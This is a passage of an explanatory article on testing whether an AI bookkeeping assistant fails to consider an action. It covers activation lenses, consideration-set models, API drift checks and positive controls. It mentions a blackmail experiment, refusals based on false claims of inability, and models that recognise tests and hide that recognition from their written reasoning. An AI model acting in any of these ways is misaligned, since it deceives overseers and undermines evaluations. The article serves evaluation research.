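Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, t′ is position t or a later one, W is the fixed matrix that produces the model's token scores, and norm is a rescaling step.

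The lens gives its highest scores to words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over those contexts removes effects specific to one text. The lens can find a word that nobody put in the prompt, whereas the probe of Gekhman and colleagues scored answers that someone had supplied.

The middle layers are useful for finding an option the model has not written down. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next word the model will write.

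### What swapping a word changes

A word that appears in the lens may have no effect on the answer, so the researchers test for an effect by swapping the word for another. Every token has its own direction in the activations. The researchers measure how strongly "spider" and "ant" are present, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. For example, if "spider" measured 3.0 and "ant" 0.2, the new values would be 0.2 and 3.0. After the swap, the model gives the number of legs as 6.

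On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the answer for the new concept the most probable in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The words in the lens therefore often represent concepts the model uses in its reasoning, though many swaps fail.

Another experiment comes closer to a decision about an action. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and included a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" when the outcome was happy and the model chose A, and words such as "switch" when it was sad and the model chose B. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both cases.

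However, the prompt mentioned both strategies, and only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. The lens may show the assistant's preferred action clearly and the rejected one faintly or not at all, which is a drawback for a tester looking for the rejected option.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was answering questions about the language or continuing the text. Swapping it for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

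Conversely, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 used line length to break text at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the prompt included a question about how long the lines were, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. If paying a routine invoice is more like breaking a line than like answering a question, the lens may reveal little about how the assistant came to pay it.

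Writing out the reasoning may also change what the lens shows. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest lens words at each position, maths performance fell much more if the model had to answer directly than if it wrote out its steps. They suggest that writing the steps down reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

### How many concepts are held at once

In the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are typically active at each position. The researchers got this number by rebuilding each activation from as few directions as possible, stopping when adding another improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would.

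This doesn't mean that the model considers 25 actions at once, because several words can belong to one idea. When the model had read only "shark", for example, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". These directions also account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside them.

The researchers compare this small set to a "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which information enters a limited shared space and becomes available to the rest of the brain. The paper reports some competition for a place in the set, and candidate actions might compete in this way too. It leaves open whether this competition resembles the sharp, all-or-nothing entry that the theory describes in people. The researchers also note that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

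### Reading the lens for an action

The basic lens reads single tokens, and the paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases. With the basic version, the tester has to look for words that suggest the action, such as "notify" or "disclose". She also needs a comparison, such as an invoice that matches its purchase order. Suppose "notify" is among the ten strongest words in 60 of 200 runs with the undercharged invoice and in 8 of 200 with the matching one. The undercharge would clearly have made the word more common, but the assistant might be preparing to notify the manager.

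She could replace "manager" with "supplier" in the activations and see whether the assistant writes to the supplier. If it did, that would show that these words help determine whom it contacts, but she would have introduced the option herself, just as if she had named it in the prompt. The blackmail experiment avoided this problem because the model came up with the threat itself.

The prompt shouldn't mention the option, even to rule it out. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than with no instruction about it. A line such as "Do not contact suppliers about errors" could therefore produce the words the tester is looking for.

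She also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell models online generally don't provide. Studying an open model is no substitute for studying the company's own.

If "notify" and similar words never appear, the option may still have come up as a phrase that the basic lens can't read, or too weakly to rank among the strongest words. The assistant could also have used the idea without leaving any trace in the lens, as it did with the line lengths. The 191 runs with no mention of the option in the written reasoning are also inconclusive, because the assistant doesn't have to write down everything that affects what it does. So a clear plan to tell the supplier in even one run is more informative to the tester than the lack of any mention in all the others.

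## Deciding whether an option is absent

The tester has sampled the assistant, asked it for lists, scored supplied actions, changed the context and read its reasoning. With its ordinary prompt, the assistant never told the supplier about the undercharge. Whether she can call that option absent depends on which of four claims she means. All invoice figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Invoice example |
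|---|---|---|
| The option did not appear in this sample | A written definition, a complete record of the runs, and a judge who would have recognised the option | True of the 200 runs |
| Its rate in this context is below a stated bound | Independent runs with fixed settings, their number chosen in advance | Below 1.5%, with 95% confidence |
| It did not appear in any tested context | A list of the contexts and the number of runs in each, including contexts likely to bring the option up | False: it appeared twice when the assistant had the role of accountant |
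| The model cannot produce it | Evidence about every possible context | False: the assistant did it in 118 of 200 runs when the prompt named it |

The claim about the sample covers only first actions, because the tester recorded only the assistant's first action in each run. She can't rule out that the assistant would write to the supplier later, for example after the manager replied.

A claim about several contexts depends on the number of runs in each one. If an option never appears in ten contexts with 20 runs each, its rate in any single context could still be as high as 14%. The 1.5% bound from all 200 runs applies only to the average over the ten contexts.

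The claim that a model cannot produce an option covers every context anyone might supply, so sampling can't prove it, though a single sample containing the option disproves it. A tester can justify the claim when the limit lies in the software. For example, an assistant with no tool for writing to suppliers can't write to them, which the tester can establish by checking its permissions rather than by sampling.

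### An option that came up and lost

Ruth and Omar, two hypothetical bookkeepers, each handle 200 undercharged invoices. Ruth never thinks of telling the supplier about the error. Omar thinks of it every time but always prefers to ask the manager. Both ask the manager 200 times, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

This problem is general. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) points out that any choice could come from someone who considered only the option she picked. *When the Universe is Too Big* (Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues, 2025) proves that even knowing how much the chooser likes each option isn't enough to determine which options she considered.

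In their model, option i comes up with probability p_i, independently of the others. The chooser then picks among the options that came up, with probabilities that depend on their utilities (how much she likes them):

P(i | C) = exp(u_i) / Σ_(j in C) exp(u_j)

Here C is the consideration set and u_i is the utility of option i. If too few options enter C, the chooser starts again. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues show that different values of p_i can produce exactly the same choices, even when every utility is known. The result also holds when the chooser ranks several options each time.

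Suppose Ruth and Omar sometimes don't think of asking the manager, but both prefer that option whenever they do. They tell the supplier only when they think of doing so and don't think of asking the manager.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the manager comes up | 50% | 90% |
| Telling the supplier comes up | 11% | 100% |
| Share of choices: ask the manager | 90% | 90% |
| Share of choices: tell the supplier | 10% | 10% |

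For Ruth, the supplier option comes up in one attempt in nine (about 11%), and it comes up alone in 1/9 × 0.50, or 5.6%, of attempts. At least one option comes up in 55.6% of attempts, so the supplier option is alone in 10% of those (5.6 / 55.6). For Omar, the supplier option always comes up, and it comes up alone in 10% of attempts. Ruth and Omar have the same preferences and make the same choices, but the supplier option comes up nine times as often for Omar.

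Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) shows that a tester can infer the consideration sets from choices if the chooser picks with equal probability from the options she considers. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014), the chooser always picks her favourite of the options she considers, and a tester can infer how often she considers each option by comparing her choices from different menus. *Random consideration and choice* (Horan, 2018) notes that models of this kind include cases where the chooser picks nothing, which may be hard to observe. A tester has no good reason to assume that a language model follows either choice rule.

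Another approach is to remove the option and see whether the assistant's other actions change. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how behaviour can reveal which options a chooser considers. It assumes that removing an option she had not considered leaves her consideration set unchanged, a condition called an attention filter. Under this condition, if the tester blocks messages to suppliers and the assistant's other actions change, the assistant must have considered such messages. If nothing changes, the assistant may never have considered them, or it may have considered them and always rejected them. The condition is also doubtful for language models. Rajput and colleagues found that adding an option with almost no probability still shifted the odds between the others, so removing one might do the same.

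### Bounds on how often an option comes up

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues can still limit the possible values. Suppose the chooser prefers option i to option j but picks i less often. Then i must come up less often than j. If c is the rate at which she picks i divided by the rate at which she picks j, their bound is

p_i / (1 − p_i) ≤ c × p_j / (1 − p_j)

Suppose a separate test shows that the assistant prefers telling the supplier to holding the payment. The assistant held the payment in 6% of the 200 runs and told the supplier in at most 1.5%, so c is at most 0.25. If holding the payment comes up half the time, telling the supplier comes up at most 20% of the time. Allowing for sampling error in the 6% figure would raise this limit to about a third.

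This would be useful evidence that the option usually doesn't come up, but it depends on the preference test, which has to name both actions and so changes the context. It also assumes that the two options come up independently. If the assistant prefers holding the payment, the formula gives no upper limit on how often telling the supplier comes up.

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues applied their bounds to a psychology experiment with about 2,900 Americans. Participants rated how much each of ten randomly chosen states had contributed to US history. They were also asked to name, without a list, the three states that had contributed most. The researchers estimated each state's utility from the ratings, because that question supplied the states, and then used the unprompted answers to bound how often each state came to mind. Massachusetts and Virginia each came to mind at least 59% of the time,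 and Missouri at most 11%.

These limits depend heavily on the assumption that participants considered at least 15 states on average. If the average were ten, the error term alone in the upper-bound formula would exceed 100% for a state of average weight, so the formula would rule nothing out. In the invoice example, the tester would have to guess how many actions the assistant considers on average, which is part of what she is trying to find out.

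*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 survey of methods for such problems, describes adding assumptions or collecting richer data as ways to proceed. For a language model, the richer data that is easiest to get is its written reasoning. If that reasoning never mentions telling the supplier, the tester can still use the direct choice between that option and the assistant's usual action, which shows whether the assistant would probably have rejected the option even if it had considered it.

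### Refusals that look like missing options

Training can teach a model to decline an action it could otherwise take. The usual sign is a false claim of inability, such as "I can't contact outside parties" from an assistant with a working email tool.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes long dialogues in which a model refused, giving reasons such as "this is not functionally possible." The paper compares these refusals with the model's normal performance and with its answers under hypothetical roles, and infers that policy, rather than missing information, caused them. This is only an interpretation of conversations, made without access to the model's internal states or training details.

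The tester can check for a refusal by asking the assistant to draft the message for a colleague, then asking it directly to send one. If it drafts a good message but won't send it, it has the idea and can express it. She should also read the 82 runs in which the prompt named the option and the assistant did something else. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and these categories would suit the 82 runs too. An assistant that asks the manager for permission to write to the supplier has partly complied, while one that ignores the suggestion may not have refused.

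Activations may not show whether a model lacks an option or is withholding it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share an internal component, and that the model adds features specific to each type. A detector that responds to the shared component would therefore show that the model is declining, but not why.

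### A model that recognises the test

A model that thinks it is being tested may act differently, for example by withholding an action it would otherwise take. The model could recognize the test from the invoice, since $10,000 and $14,000 are suspiciously round amounts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's activations. At the best layer, it scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the models do. Evidence about behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which changing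 a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, and another in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the model's answers.

A remark such as "this looks like a test" in the reasoning is an obvious sign that the model suspects a test, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

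The best check is to compare the test with real work by counting what the assistant did with undercharged invoices in company records from before anyone planned a test. If it asked the manager in 60% of test runs but only 30% of real cases, the test doesn't represent its ordinary conduct, whatever the reason. Using old invoices with their original amounts and attachments would make the test more realistic. Neither method can rule out that the model withholds an action everywhere the tester looks.

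### A model that changes during the test

A model's provider may update it, compress it to save money, or edit a system prompt that customers never see. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The true number is uncertain because no provider confirmed a change and the researchers deliberately ignored small shifts.

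They found an average of 0.86 changes per service per year, which means a two-week test has about a 3% chance of including one. The rate ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 services to 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks.

A sudden shift in how often the common actions appear suggests that the model changed during sampling. Suppose 80 of the 121 requests to the manager came in the first 100 runs and only 41 in the last 100. Chance would almost never produce such a split. If the model changed halfway through, only the last 100 runs describe the current version, so the upper bound on the rate of telling the supplier rises from 1.5% to 3%.

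Chauvin and colleagues offer a cheap check. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Later they repeat this and calculate the average difference between the two batches:

S = (1/m) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here m is the number of different tokens in the two batches, and a_i and b_i are token i's average log-probabilities in the first and second batches. The test then shuffles the replies between the batches many times. If the shuffled batches rarely differ as much as the original ones, the service has probably changed. Checking every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

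Only 23% of the services available through one large gateway returned log-probabilities. For the others, *You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of generated text. The tester also has to send these checks through the bookkeeping assistant. If she sends "x" directly to the underlying model, she won't detect a change the company has made to the assistant's system prompt.

### Absence that depends on the answer format

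An option can also be missing because of how the tester asks for an answer. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models play up to 500 survey respondents, each described by four attributes such as age and education. In one format, the simulated respondent ticked every answer that applied. In the other, it gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100.

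The main analysis covered three survey questions and counted each answer option once per model, giving 128 option-model pairs. In 66 of these pairs, no simulated respondent chose the option in the tick-box format, but every option received some probability in the probability format. The options nobody chose included common experiences. For two of the five models, no simulated respondent had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had.

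The contrast with zero is partly a result of how the comparison is made. An average of 500 probabilities is zero only if every one of them is zero, so a model can avoid a gap by giving each option 1%. Even this format sometimes left gaps. In a further test on specific demographic groups, one model gave exactly zero to 8 of 13 options for one group. The probabilities could also be far too high. On a German question that allowed at most two answers, the average probabilities from two models added up to 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for real people.

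The effective sample was also smaller than 500, because the respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions and answers to the same description were nearly identical. If each description counts as one observation, a zero is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5% to 5%, instead of 0.6%. The smaller sample still can't explain the missing emergency room visits. Two alternative wordings of the instructions, tested with one model on one question, did not reduce the number of missing options. Doudkin, who discloses a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, treats the zeros as observations and states that "zero selections in 500 respondents is not impossibility".

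In the invoice case, the assistant told the supplier in none of the 200 runs where it had to act, but it included that option in 6 of 20 lists. The tester should therefore report the option as "absent when acting", because "absent" alone would contradict the lists.

### Positive controls

A count of zero is little evidence that an option is absent if the procedure would have missed it even when present. A positive control checks for this by running the procedure on an option the tester knows is available.

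The simplest one is an invoice that is $4,000 too high. Suppose the assistant writes to the supplier about the overcharge in 171 of 200 runs. This shows that its email tool works, that it can raise a billing error with a supplier, and that the judge recognises such messages. So a broken tool can't explain the zero for undercharges.

To test the judge on the target option itself, the tester can make 20 extra runs with a prompt that tells the assistant to inform the supplier of the undercharge. She mixes these answers with the 200 ordinary ones and has the judge classify them all, with nothing to show which are which. If the judge identifies all 20, its sensitivity is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The messages to the supplier should vary in form, because a test with 20 blunt announcements wouldn't show whether the judge can detect the same option when it is phrased as a polite question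 about the price.

She can also use prompts to create two copies of the assistant that differ as Ruth and Omar do. She tells one copy, "Ask the manager about every discrepancy." She tells the other, "For every discrepancy, compare asking the manager with telling the supplier, then ask the manager." Both should ask the manager every time, but she knows that only the second prompt includes the option of telling the supplier. If she can't distinguish the copies by coding their written reasoning, her method can't detect an option that was considered and rejected. If she can, she has shown that the method works when the prompt requires an explicit comparison, which is easier to detect than a passing thought.

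The history experiment is a precedent with human participants. They rated ten states given in the question, so their answers revealed their preferences without uncertainty about which states came to mind.

Donnelly and colleagues went further and trained a model so that they had a known answer to check against. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, learned to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to leave this recognition out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared, but none of their methods did so reliably, including ten simple classifiers, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations.

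This is a reason not to treat a blank result from these methods as evidence that an option is absent. However, a control depends on the tester knowing the right answer, and the sign is an imperfect label. On one set of agent tasks, it appeared in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt stated that the interaction was a test. Some of the failures may therefore come from the label and not from the methods.

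### A model report

The tester reports the reasoning separately from her other results because it was recorded under the earlier system prompt, which did not tell the assistant to settle discrepancies before paying.

| Test | Result for telling the supplier |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, first action | 0 of 200 runs |
| Requests for ten options | 6 of 20 lists, median position 7 |
| Log-probability of one wording | −14.4, against −21.0 for the placebo |
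| Role of accountant | 2 of 200 runs |
| Long relationship mentioned | 9 of 200 runs |
| Advising a colleague | Recommended in 31 of 200 runs |
| Hint about who else is affected | 74 of 200 runs |
| Option named | 118 of 200 runs |
| Written reasoning, earlier prompt | Mentioned in 9 of 200 runs |
| Control: supplier overcharged | Wrote to the supplier in 171 of 200 runs |
| Control: judge given 20 known cases | Found all 20 |

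She shouldn't write that the assistant "does not consider telling the supplier". The lists don't prove that it does, because a request for ten options can create some of them, but nine mentions in its reasoning show that the idea sometimes came up under a similar prompt. A defensible report would read:

In 200 runs on one undercharged invoice, the assistant never began by telling the supplier. With 95% confidence, it does so in fewer than 1.5% of runs with this invoice and prompt. It can do so, and did in 9 of 200 runs that included a sentence about the long relationship with the supplier. These tests do not establish whether the assistant fails to consider the option in ordinary work or considers it and chooses another. The result applies to the model version, system prompt and settings listed below, on the dates of the test.

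Even without knowing which explanation is right, the company can add an instruction that tells the assistant to report undercharges to suppliers, then repeat the 200 runs. If the assistant still rarely reports them, the problem is more likely to be a refusal or a competing instruction.
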